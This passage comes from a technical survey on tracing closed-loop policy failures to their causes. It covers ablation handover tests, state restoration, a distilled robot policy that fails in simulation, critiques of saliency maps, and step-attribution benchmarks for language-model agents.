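Ablating the component from step 120 onward does little harm, but ablating it from step 80 onward does nearly as much harm as ablating it for the whole run. The policy therefore needs the component mainly between steps 80 and 120. The largest loss in the handover test fell in the same interval, so the two tests together are good evidence that the failure starts there.

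The reverse test also has to produce the same kind of failure as the original run. If the arm lost its grip in the original run but swings into the table in the newly ablated one, the second failure does not explain the first. A simple check is to compare the point of failure and the path leading up to it in both runs. Like the handover test, the reverse test needs a control, because the intact policy might also fail in some continuations of a run that originally succeeded.

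### When several steps share the cause

The two tests can disagree. Suppose an ablation makes the arm grip the bowl too near the rim and then carry it too fast. A firm grip survives the fast movement and a weak grip survives a slow one, but the combination usually fails:

| | Normal carrying | Fast carrying |
|---|---|---|
| Firm grip | 95% | 90% |
| Weak grip | 90% | 10% |

If the intact policy takes over after the weak grip, it carries the bowl slowly and succeeds in 90% of rollouts, so by the handover test, almost all of the loss occurs during carrying. In the reverse test, success stays at 90% if the ablation starts after a firm grip but falls to 10% if it starts before the grip. By this test, the loss comes from the grip. Both results are correct, because preventing either error would prevent most failures.

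Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses *Shapley values* to divide responsibility in such cases. The method adds the errors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each error's contribution. In this example, a weak grip lowers the success rate by 5 points if added first and by 80 if the fast carrying is already present. Each error averages 42.5 points, which together make up the total loss of 85. Correcting either error restores a success rate of 90%, so the equal split doesn't mean that a repair has to address both. In an artificial test case where two steps had to go wrong together, Shah's program assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to them and almost nothing to a third, irrelevant step. The exact total was 0.91.

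The number of combinations doubles with every added step, so Shah samples the orders instead of trying them all. For a long robot task, it is more practical to divide the run into a few phases, such as approaching, gripping and carrying, and test their combinations.

Shah also offers a test that needs no second policy. The program returns to step k, lets the same agent decide again and runs it forward many times. An early step can then appear important just because the agent also gets another chance at the later, decisive step. Shah therefore picks the *latest* step at which deciding again still significantly changes the outcome, but this choice depends on the number of rollouts. If the chance of rescue falls from 35% to 5% to 1% over successive steps, using more rollouts will make the smaller effects significant and move the supposed cause later. Reporting the chance of rescue at every step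 avoids this problem. Shah's tool can also run a handover test by swapping in another model from step k onwards. The validation covers artificial causal models, not real agents.

### Restoring the run

A handover is reliable only if its starting state is restored accurately. The simulator has to restore the objects' positions and speeds, its own internal variables, and any actions the policy has planned but not yet carried out. On a real robot, a person can put the bowl back but can't reproduce its slip or speed.

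Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that restoring a saved state can go wrong unnoticed. They saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated task in which software tools failed at random, then continued from each with a fixed program in place of a language model. A checksum found the saved copies identical. Yet continuations from the restored copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Five copies of the same state still agreed with one another every time.

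The copies lacked the simulator's position in its sequence of random numbers. They all restarted from the same wrong position, so comparing them with one another could not reveal the mistake. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 continuations matched the original. The important check is therefore to restore a state, change nothing and compare the continuation with the original run.

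Estimating a recovery rate only requires continuations that are typical of what could follow from the restored state, not an exact match to the original run. In the same experiment, restored and original runs always had the same final task score, even though they differed along the way. A claim about what would have happened in one particular run does require that run's exact random numbers.

If the policy is recurrent, the recovery rate also depends on which memory the intact policy starts with. If recovery is 30% when it keeps the altered memory and 85% when its memory is recomputed from the recorded observations, most of the damage is in the memory.

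### A robot policy that passed its tests

*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026), a single-author workshop study, follows one late failure in detail. Jia removed four of the 12 transformer layers in the original policy, Octo-Base, and trained the smaller network (the *student*) to imitate the original (the *teacher*). The student kept 86% of the parameters.

On 600 recorded trajectories, the student's accuracy in predicting the gripper's state was 0.996 times the teacher's, and its score for the direction of movement was 1.000 times the teacher's. But when controlling a simulated arm that had to put an eggplant in a basket, the student succeeded in 0 of 72 rollouts, while the teacher succeeded in 40 of 72.

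The offline scores did not rule this out. They measure each policy's average error against recorded demonstrations, and two policies with the same average error can still make different mistakes. The recordings also came from different scenes from those in the simulated rollouts.

Jia then counted how far each policy got in 24 rollouts:

| Policy | Object moved | Grasped | Held for five steps | Reached the basket |
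|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 20 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Student | 18 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Student, more training on the same data | 19 | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| Student, extra recordings of similar tasks | 20 | 12 | 10 | 0 |

The student is worse than the teacher at grasping, but it falls furthest behind after the grasp. The teacher delivered the eggplant in 15 of the 19 rollouts in which it grasped it. At that rate, the student would have delivered it in about nine of its 11, but it delivered it in none. Counting only rollouts with a successful grasp probably favours the student, as in the earlier placement example, so this selection is unlikely to explain the student's failure to deliver.

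These counts show where the student stops making progress, but the cause could be earlier. For example, the student might hold the eggplant at an angle that makes it hard to carry. Jia did not run a handover test, in which the teacher would take over just after the student's grasps. If the teacher then delivered the eggplant about 79% of the time, its usual rate, the problem would be in the student's carrying, whereas if the teacher failed too, the problem would be in the grasp.

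### The downward commands

Jia compared the two policies' commands on four start scenes. On average, the student commanded 6.7 mm less upward movement per step than the teacher. The difference was 6.9 mm in the first third of the rollout, 2.8 mm in the middle third and 10.3 mm in the last. After the successful retraining described below, the student commanded an average of 0.9 mm more upward movement per step than the teacher.

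A lack of lift would explain why the eggplant never reached the basket. But the teacher also failed from all four of these starts, and the student grasped the eggplant in only two of them, so these starts may not be typical. The policies had also moved into different states by the time of most comparisons, so some of the difference in their commands may come from the scenes they faced and not from how they responded. Replaying the same images to both policies would separate these two causes. The commands already differed in the first third, long before the failure to carry became visible.

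### Four remedies that failed

Training the student for 5,000 more steps on the same data left it at 0 of 24, and a separate run of 10,000 steps ended at 0 of 36. More training, at least in these amounts, therefore did not fix the failure.

Adding recordings from the Bridge dataset, which covers similar tasks, cut the gap between the student's and the teacher's gripper-closing rates from 16.1 to 6.5 percentage points. Success stayed at 0 of 24, so matching the teacher's average behaviour more closely was not enough.

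Next, Jia added a fixed upward offset to every command. If the student were correct except for a constant downward bias, an offset close to the 6.7 mm difference should have helped. Offsets from 2 to 20 mm never gave the student more than one success in 36 rollouts. The offsets clearly affected the arm, because the teacher's successes fell from 19 to 16, 8, 3 and 0 as the offset rose from 0 to 8 mm in steps of 2 mm.

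The last attempt was a clamp, a program that raised any vertical command below a set minimum, starting from the first command to close the gripper. The two settings tested changed the average vertical command from 6.6 mm downward to 1.2 and 3.1 mm upward. The student still grasped the eggplant in 16 or 17 of 36 rollouts, but it succeeded in only 0 and 2 rollouts under the two settings, compared with 2 of 36 without the clamp.

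### Why the clamp tests more than the offset

A policy can counteract an offset by commanding a larger downward movement at the next step. If an offset doesn't fix the problem, the downward commands may still be the cause, because the policy may have replaced the ones that the offset cancelled. A clamp acts on the final command, after the policy has responded to the image, so the movement never falls below the minimum, however strongly the policy commands the arm downward.

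The timing of the intervention also matters. Jia's offsets applied from the start, and those of 8 mm or more prevented every policy from grasping, so they could not fairly test a correction of 10.3 mm, the average difference in the last third. The clamp acted only once the gripper had begun to close, so it did not change the approach.

Blocking downward commands with the clamp was not enough to restore success. This doesn't show that the vertical commands were harmless, since the student may have made other errors. The arm's commanded sideways movement roughly doubled under the clamp, although Jia bases this on only a few rollouts. A minimum vertical command is also wrong whenever the arm needs to rise by a particular amount or come down over the basket.

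A partial handover would be more informative. At each step, the researcher could compute the teacher's command for the current scene but use only its vertical part, leaving the rest to the student. Repeating this for sideways movement, rotation and the gripper, alone and in pairs, would show which errors are enough to cause the failure. If no single replacement helps but a pair does, the failure comes from errors in more than one part of the command.

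### What the successful retraining leaves open

Finally, Jia recorded 324 successful rollouts of the teacher in the simulator and retrained the student, using these rollouts for half of each training batch. A control run had the same settings and number of steps but used only the original data. On start scenes that were not in the recordings, the retrained student succeeded in 18 of 36 rollouts and the teacher in 17. The control never succeeded in more than 1 of 36.

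This comparison is much stronger evidence than the four failed remedies, because the two training runs differed only in their data. It also shows that eight layers are enough for this task. The 36 rollouts come from just 12 scenes, each run with three random seeds, so the retrained student could still be noticeably better or worse than the teacher, but the difference between 18 and at most 1 is far too large to be due to chance.

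The new data differed from the old in several ways. They came from the scene in which Jia tested the policy, had the simulator's visual style, contained only successes and used the teacher's actions as labels. They also replaced half of the original data. Jia argues against some of these differences as explanations for the restored success. For instance, the student handled the early stages fairly well, so unfamiliar images are unlikely to be the whole problem. But we can't tell from the experiment which difference was responsible.

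Jia prefers the interpretation that the student lacked training in the states it reaches when it acts by itself. The repair data do not test this directly, because they contain states that the *teacher* reached. A researcher could test it by comparing DAgger, using the teacher as the expert, against training on an equal number of teacher rollouts. Adding failed teacher rollouts would test the effect of keeping only successes.

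A successful repair also doesn't show where in the network the original defect was, because the training could have either restored what the removed layers did or taught the remaining layers another way to complete the task.

### Why language-model agents are harder to trace

Aghzal and colleagues argue that standard interpretability tools rest on three assumptions that often fail for agents. The first is locality, the idea that a few components or input positions produce the behaviour. The second is a stationary baseline, which lets the researcher compare two runs that differ in one respect. The third is a closed system, in which everything that determines the outcome lies inside the model. A web agent's input changes with each page, and the same decision can succeed one day and fail the next because somebody has updated the site.

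Their web agent invented 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, naming page elements that were not available. They first looked for the components responsible. The best of many combined edits tripled the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward output of three layers. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. If these rates held for the whole dataset, the edit would correct about 60 actions and spoil about 34.

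Steering along a single direction corrected far more of them, 85% with the original list of actions and 58% with a reformatted one. The failure can therefore often be corrected at a single point in the network, despite the poor result for components. Many components may contribute to a signal that is easy to change once it has formed.

Some edits also produced the wrong kind of failure. Without edits, the agent invented plausible page elements, such as a search box for a car's make and model on a page that had none. Amplifying one feed-forward layer tenfold instead made the agent write a meaningless name followed by a long row of zeros. Such an edit makes a valid action invalid, but probably by a different mechanism.

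A probe at the end of the prompt could also predict an invented action before the agent had written anything. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen invented action above a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues infer that the agent commits to the wrong action early and that this commitment may depend on previous steps. The probe shows that the signal precedes the text, but only within the same step. It might also detect pages where this agent tends to go wrong, for example because they lack a search box. Tracing the error to an earlier page would require returning to that page, changing the decision there and letting the agent continue.

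### Errors that return through the context

A language-model agent reads its own earlier text at every step, so an error can affect later decisions even if it changed nothing in the environment. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a simple task. The model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. In each turn, it got one word and had to add that word's number to a running total.

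The experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make the next answer wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier errors rose.

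Context length alone could not explain the effect, because the histories were equally long. Larger models handled long histories better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history contained no errors. But they too became less accurate when the history contained errors.

A small calculation shows how such feedback adds up. Suppose a model makes errors at a rate of ε after a clean history, and each percentage point of errors in the history adds β points to that rate. In the long run, the error rate p settles where

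p = ε + βp, so p = ε / (1 − β)

A feedback loop that runs entirely through the text amplifies an ε of 1% to a rate of 2% if β is 0.5 and 10% if β is 0.9. If β is 1 or more, the rate keeps rising until the straight-line relationship breaks down.

Sinha and colleagues also found ways to limit the effect of earlier errors on later answers. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct results, or because the software removed the reasoning from previous turns. Showing the model only its most recent turns also helped, but the task suits this remedy because the model needs only the latest total. Asking models to check their earlier work did not solve the problem.

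In a later experiment, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted blocks of text into the context while models kept a written counter. The blocks harmed the counter far more than they harmed the processing of individual items. Information that a model has to write down and read back at every step therefore seems especially vulnerable.

It is less clear how often errors in context cause failures in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20%, 48% and 33% of them resembled this effect. But a reader cannot tell from the record whether an agent repeated a failed search because of its own earlier text or because the website offered nothing better.

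A handover can measure how much the text in an agent's history contributes to a late failure. The researcher returns to the same page and lets the agent continue with either its original history or a corrected one. If recovery rises from 30% to 70%, the history text accounts for 40 percentage points. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call the corrected version a *healed history* and recommend comparing it with a neutral history of the same length. They also note that if the agent has already sent a wrong payment, a history without that payment contradicts the account balance, creating a situation that could never arise naturally. To measure the payment's full effect, the researcher has to start before it.

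Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models saw the same wrong claim either as their own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing the source raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. They also cite a study of errors that carry forward through the environment. Coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task started from a correct copy of the program, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes.

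### Assigning a failure to a step

Running these tests on every failure takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried having a language model read the record and name the responsible step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The best method tested named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

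Newer models do better on this dataset, called Who&When. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that five recent commercial models found the step in 43% to 52% of short logs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of longer logs, which average 29. Judging from the percentages, the test set had only 28 long logs, so the best and worst of these models differ by four logs on that part.

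Small models seem to contain more information than their answers show. On the short logs, Qwen 7B named the right step in 12.7% of cases, but a probe on its activations found it in 47.6%. The probe learned from human labels, so it may partly reflect where people tend to place the blame.

The labels are uncertain because the annotators read the logs without rerunning the agents with the error corrected. Which step is selected also depends on the convention. In the example with the weak grip and the fast carrying, the earliest decisive error is the grip, while Shah's rule would select the carrying. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps may qualify and that the step with the visible symptom need not be one of them, but it keeps the earliest as the target.

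Canale and Soulis test proposed corrections by rerunning the agent, without using labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes a replacement action for one step. The program restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue from there five times. The model's score is the success rate of these runs minus the success rate of a control that keeps the agent's own action. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable.

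One run shows why a single label can mislead. The agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43, just before the end. Seven models proposed a better email at that step, and five of five continuations succeeded, against one of five in the control. Two others proposed looking up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded, against none in the control. Five continuations are too few to rank these repairs, but there may well have been more than one step where a single action could have made the run succeed. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the success rate fell from three in five to zero.

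A failure can sometimes be repaired at a later step than the one that caused it, as when a late email compensates for an early oversight. But the last step is usually not the best choice. When Canale and Soulis forced one model to intervene there, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. They cite a finding that always naming the last step would be correct in 67% to 96% of cases on some label-based benchmarks, so a high score on those benchmarks is possible without understanding the failure.

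*CausalFlow* (2026) also replaces individual steps and checks whether the failure turns into a success. When it cannot rerun the task, it predicts the outcome, which brings back some of the uncertainty of reading a log.

*Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to the first dataset, applies the reverse test. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts an error and lets the run continue, which produced 12,326 failures with a known error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only errors that turned a success into a failure. But if an agent fails in 10% of continuations anyway, this filter will also keep about a tenth of the harmless errors. Continuing each run several times with and without the inserted error would identify the harmless ones.

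## Judging whether an explanation has been shown

Someone deciding whether to put a robot into service may read that a component of its policy "tracks the bowl". The experiments behind the claim may support only something weaker, for instance that the component's activations correlate with the bowl's position. Several common errors widen a claim in this way, and most leave a sign in the published results:

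| Error | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a strategy off a saliency map | No possible result would contradict the story | Move the object and observe the behaviour |
| Taking an offline score for competence | All the evidence is error on recordings | Run the policy in closed loop |
| Confusing two variables that move together | They correlate in every rollout | Make them vary independently |
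| Comparing results at a floor or ceiling | The controls also score near 0% or 100% | Use a weaker edit, other start states or a continuous measure |
| Reading general damage as a specific role | Random edits or unrelated tasks show similar losses | Predict which failures will increase and which will not |
| Generalising from one environment | Every test used the training dynamics | Change the dynamics and predict the new effect beforehand |

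### Stories from saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an image according to how strongly they affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. They blurred a small patch of one frame and compared the agent's logits, the numbers that it converts into action probabilities, with those for the original frame:

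saliency = ½ × ‖original logits − logits with the patch blurred‖²

This measures a change in action on a fixed state, so it leaves out everything that happens later in the game. Greydanus and colleagues still used the maps to explain whole strategies. Their Pong agent often won with a shot that its opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent, but they did not test this by changing the opponent's behaviour.

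"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" reports a test of saliency maps in a case where the answer was known. Some agents were trained on frames with added pixels that gave away an expert's next move, and control agents on frames with random pixels in the same place. The two kinds of agent looked alike in play, but the maps showed which ones relied on the hints. Of 31 students, 48% judged the hint-reading agent more robust after watching ordinary videos, and 26% did so after seeing the maps. Saliency maps can therefore reveal a cue that an agent depends on, but that falls far short of revealing its strategy.

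Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had been using such maps. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. All 46 treated salient regions as the agent's focus, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence, which in one case consisted of more saliency maps. Some claims were impossible to refute, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

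{objects} are salient → the agent has learned {representation} → this produces {behaviour}

They then tested three claims of this form using Toybox, a version of Atari games in which an experimenter can set the game state directly. Moving an object in the game state produces a valid frame, whereas blurring a patch of the image can produce one that the game would never show.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around above it and score quickly. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent aimed at tunnels. If so, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the experimenters moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern,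 so the saliency depended on the tunnel's position.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which could suggest that the agent used the score to guide its route. The experimenters reset the score at intervals, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. These interventions reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original pattern. Across these conditions, changes in reward and saliency were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27).

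The last claim was that the Amidar agent watched nearby enemies to avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies themselves, no correlation exceeded about 0.06 in magnitude, and none differed reliably from zero.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. But their own Breakout test measured saliency rather than how the agent played, and an agent could aim at a moved tunnel even if its map looked different. Counting how often the ball goes through the moved tunnel would help show whether it does. The Amidar test did measure play and showed that the displayed score affects it. However, an unfamiliar number might just disrupt the network, so the worse play does not show that the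 agent uses the score as a guide.

### Saliency after 2019

Saliency maps remain popular. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works under saliency maps and five under counterfactual states, and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how saliency changes during training and presents this as a step beyond exploratory use. Measuring saliency makes maps easier to compare, but the saliency scores measured in Amidar barely changed when performance changed greatly.

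Explanation methods are hard to improve without known correct explanations to check them against. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console so that researchers can apply gradient-based explanation methods to it and compare the results with the console's known workings. The rebuilt console exactly reproduces the memory and screen of the reference emulator on all 64 games tested. So far, they have demonstrated the comparison only in a qualitative study of the path from joystick to screen. Knowing how the console works also does not provide the correct explanation of a trained agent.

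Some recent work in robotics uses attribution maps to make predictions. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) mask parts of a robot's camera image and measure the effect on the predicted action. The share of this effect that came from irrelevant parts of the image predicted how well policies would generalise, and this prediction could have failed. *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) scores whether the attribution falls on the landmark named in the instruction separately from whether the action is acceptable, so a correct turn does not count as evidence that the policy used the landmark.

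Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, compared rankings based on immediate changes in action with rankings based on complete rollouts. They divided 30 LIBERO tasks into phases and replaced one or more of OpenVLA-OFT's inputs (two camera views, the arm's position readings and the instruction) during chosen phases. They then removed the top-ranked inputs, or kept only those, and measured success:

| Basis of the ranking | Loss after removing top inputs | Success regained by keeping only top inputs |
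|---|---|---|
| Success, averaged over many combinations | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Success, replacing one input at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The scores summarise the results for the top one to five inputs. Immediate changes helped identify many of the important inputs, so they are useful for making a shortlist. Rankings from complete rollouts predicted losses better, but the comparison favours them because both the ranking and the test measured success from the same start state.

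### Offline scores and driving

Driving researchers have measured how well a policy's error on recorded actions predicts what happens when it controls the car. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer a simulated car and tested them at several points in training. These are the correlations between squared steering error and the share of completed trips, without their sign:

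| Recordings used for the offline score | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Forward camera, undisturbed expert | 0.39 |
| Forward camera, with noise added to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Three cameras, two of them facing sideways | 0.77 |

The noise and the sideways cameras add views that a car has after leaving the expert's path, where a policy needs to recover. The correlations cover only the better half of the models by offline score, which may have lowered them. Changing the error measure also strengthened the correlation. With the forward camera alone, it was 0.61 for absolute error and 0.65 for a measure that only checked for left, straight or right.

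Two of the models had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a large, brief mistake in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer systems and published scores. The offline benchmark, NAVSIM, rates a four-second plan against recorded traffic. The closed-loop benchmark, Bench2Drive, lets the system drive 220 short routes in a simulator where other vehicles react.

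| Offline measure | Systems | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded path | 7 | −0.36 |
| Avoiding collisions | 8 | 0.45 |
| Making progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| Combined NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |

The figures Wang and colleagues print for the seven systems in the first row actually give −0.14, but neither value differs reliably from zero. The 0.90 is encouraging, though with only eight systems the true correlation could plausibly be as low as about 0.5. The combined score also overrated SafeDrive, which had the best collision score and ranked third overall but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time.

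*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that offline scores often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. Offline error can therefore overstate or understate how much an ablation harms the driving. The same caution applies to the compressed robot policy's accuracy on recordings and to the variance an SAE explains. If closed-loop tests are impossible, recordings with deliberate disturbances are the best substitute.

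### Variables that move together

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the opponent's height and the ball's. A linear probe could therefore explain 99% of the variance in the ball's height (0.996² = 0.992) from an activation that encoded only the opponent's height. Testing the probe on more games would not reveal that the activation doesn't encode the ball's height, because the correlation holds in those games too.

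Saliency maps of trained agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as if the agents followed all three objects. But when the experimenters hid the opponent, an agent that normally beat it easily could no longer return the ball. Hiding an object also makes the image unfamiliar, so this test alone does not prove that the agent inferred the ball's position from the opponent's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner variation in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving whenever the ball approaches the agent. A probe for the ball's position should still work in this variation unless it relies on the opponent's position.

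An agent's habits can create similar correlations. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) used probes to check whether agents tracked a hidden state. In ten tasks, the probes looked better than they should have because the agents visited some states much more often than others. Testing the probes on random play removed this effect.

With language-model agents, a probe may detect only what is already obvious from the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained probes to predict a policy's decision from its activations while it was still reasoning. For the first 75% of the reasoning, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only the text, and they became nearly perfect only at the end. Without the baseline, the early scores would have looked like evidence of a hidden decision. The same comparison would help with the web agent whose invented actions a probe could predict before the agent had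 written anything.

### Floors and ceilings

Suppose a robot's placement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and an ablation raises the standard deviation to 1.5 cm. If the task tolerates errors of up to 3 cm, the success rate falls from 99.7% to 95.4%, a loss of about 4 points. If it tolerates only 1.5 cm, the rate falls from 86.6% to 68.3%, a loss of about 18 points. The ablation has the same effect on the arm in both tasks, but the success rate in the first task reflects little of it.

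The collision scores in Wang and colleagues' study show a ceiling effect, since all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5. This partly explains why the scores are so uninformative about driving. Floor effects cause the same problem, as when deleting certain features from π0.5's action expert brought success close to zero.

A reader should look at the results for the intact policy and the random control before looking at the difference between them. Comparisons are most informative when the intact policy succeeds often but not always and the ablated policy still succeeds sometimes.

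### General damage and specific roles

Almost any sufficiently large edit will make a policy fail, so a fall in the success rate is weak evidence that the edited component has a particular role. It helps to compare the edit with random edits of the same size and to test it on other tasks, as was done with the SAE features in robot policies. A stronger test is to predict what kind of failure the edit will cause.

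An early example, from 2020, used CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates a new level each time. The experimenters used attribution to find directions in the activations that seemed to represent particular objects. They then edited the network's weights to remove one direction permanently. If the direction for buzzsaws really represented buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws more often but still avoid enemies. Each version played 10,000 levels:

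| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw direction removed | Left-moving-enemy direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Other or several causes | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased the failures that the interpretation predicted and left most others unchanged. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It rules out general damage as the explanation, as well as the possibility that buzzsaws are the first obstacle to trouble any weakened agent. The second edit was less precise, since it also increased collisions with right-moving enemies eightfold. Enemies can turn around, which may explain part of the increase, but the edited direction could also carry some information about enemies in general.

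The experimenters also measured how much of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws the edit had removed. When they made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, buzzsaws caused it to fail in 32.2% of levels, far more than the 12.8% after the edit. The network must therefore have other ways to detect buzzsaws. The results support the claim that the direction helps the agent avoid buzzsaws, but not that it is the agent's only representation of them.

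Claims about recovery need the same kind of control. Kim and Park replaced an input early in a robot's rollout and looked for signs that a later input compensated. They counted movement as recovered if the arm came back towards its original path and the later input seemed responsible. Movement recovered in 50% of control pairs, in which the two inputs had shown almost no interaction, but in only 23% of pairs in which the inputs seemed to back each other up. An arm's return to its path is therefore poor evidence of a backup. The success rate showed compensation in 19% of the control pairs and 81% of the apparent backups, but Kim and Park warn that this measure overlaps with the one they used to select the pairs.

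### Changing the dynamics

An explanation can pass every test in one environment and still describe a shortcut that works only there. Blüml and colleagues created more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory. In one, the cars in Freeway stand still, so crossing the road is trivial. Every type of agent they tested performed worse across about 30 variations, although most of these were no harder for people.

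Such a loss shows that an agent relies on something specific to the original game, but it does not identify what. To identify it, the researcher has to use the explanation to predict a specific effect and write the prediction down before the test. If a Pong agent infers the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, freezing the opponent near the top should draw the agent's paddle upwards even when the ball arrives low. If freezing the opponent merely disrupts the agent's play, the agent's paddle should not tend to be too high when it misses.

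Control theory can make the prediction quantitative. In the tray example, deviations grow by 20% per step without corrections, and the intact policy's correction has a strength of 0.7. Suppose that an ablation leaves the success rate at 100%, and the task tolerates a deviation of 1 cm. One explanation is that the ablation cuts the correction to 0.3. Another is that it leaves the correction intact but pushes the tray by 1 mm per step. The researcher now makes the tray less stable, so that deviations grow by 35% per step:

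| Explanation | Deviation after 50 steps, original tray | Deviation after 50 steps, less stable tray |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker correction, starting from 1 mm | 0.005 mm | 11 mm, still growing |
| Constant push of 1 mm per step | 2 mm | 2.9 mm, steady |

Both explanations predict success with the original tray, but only the first predicts failure with the new one. The intact policy should still succeed with the new tray, because its correction shrinks deviations by a factor of 0.65 per step. This assumes that the policy responds to a given deviation as before, which the researcher can check by replaying observations from the new environment, and should check if the policy has a memory that might adapt.

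For a robot arm, the experimenter could change the weight of the bowl, the friction of the table or the delay before a command takes effect. A moderate change is best because the intact policy must still be able to do the task.

### Grades of evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three rungs are association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. For closed-loop policies, it is useful to divide the ladder more finely:

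| Grade | Evidence | What a reader can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A probe reads a variable from the component's activations | The information is present |
| 2 | Editing the component changes the action on recorded inputs | The component influences the next action |
| 3 | Paired rollouts show an effect beyond the noise floor and beyond random edits | The component affects the outcome in the tested states |
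| 4 | The edit causes the predicted failures and spares other abilities | The component has a specific role in this environment |
| 5 | A prediction made beforehand holds under changed dynamics | The role does not depend on one set of dynamics |
| 6 | The explanation predicts the altered policy's whole path from new start states | The explanation captures how the effect develops in the loop |

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes written reasoning that merely agrees with a policy's action from reasoning that causes it. To test for causation, an experimenter could overwrite "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the reasoning and see whether the car turns.

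Joshi and colleagues consider claims about individual cases largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Paired rollouts in a simulator make such claims easier to test, but a result for one rollout is weak evidence about others, so a single striking counterfactual does not justify a high grade.

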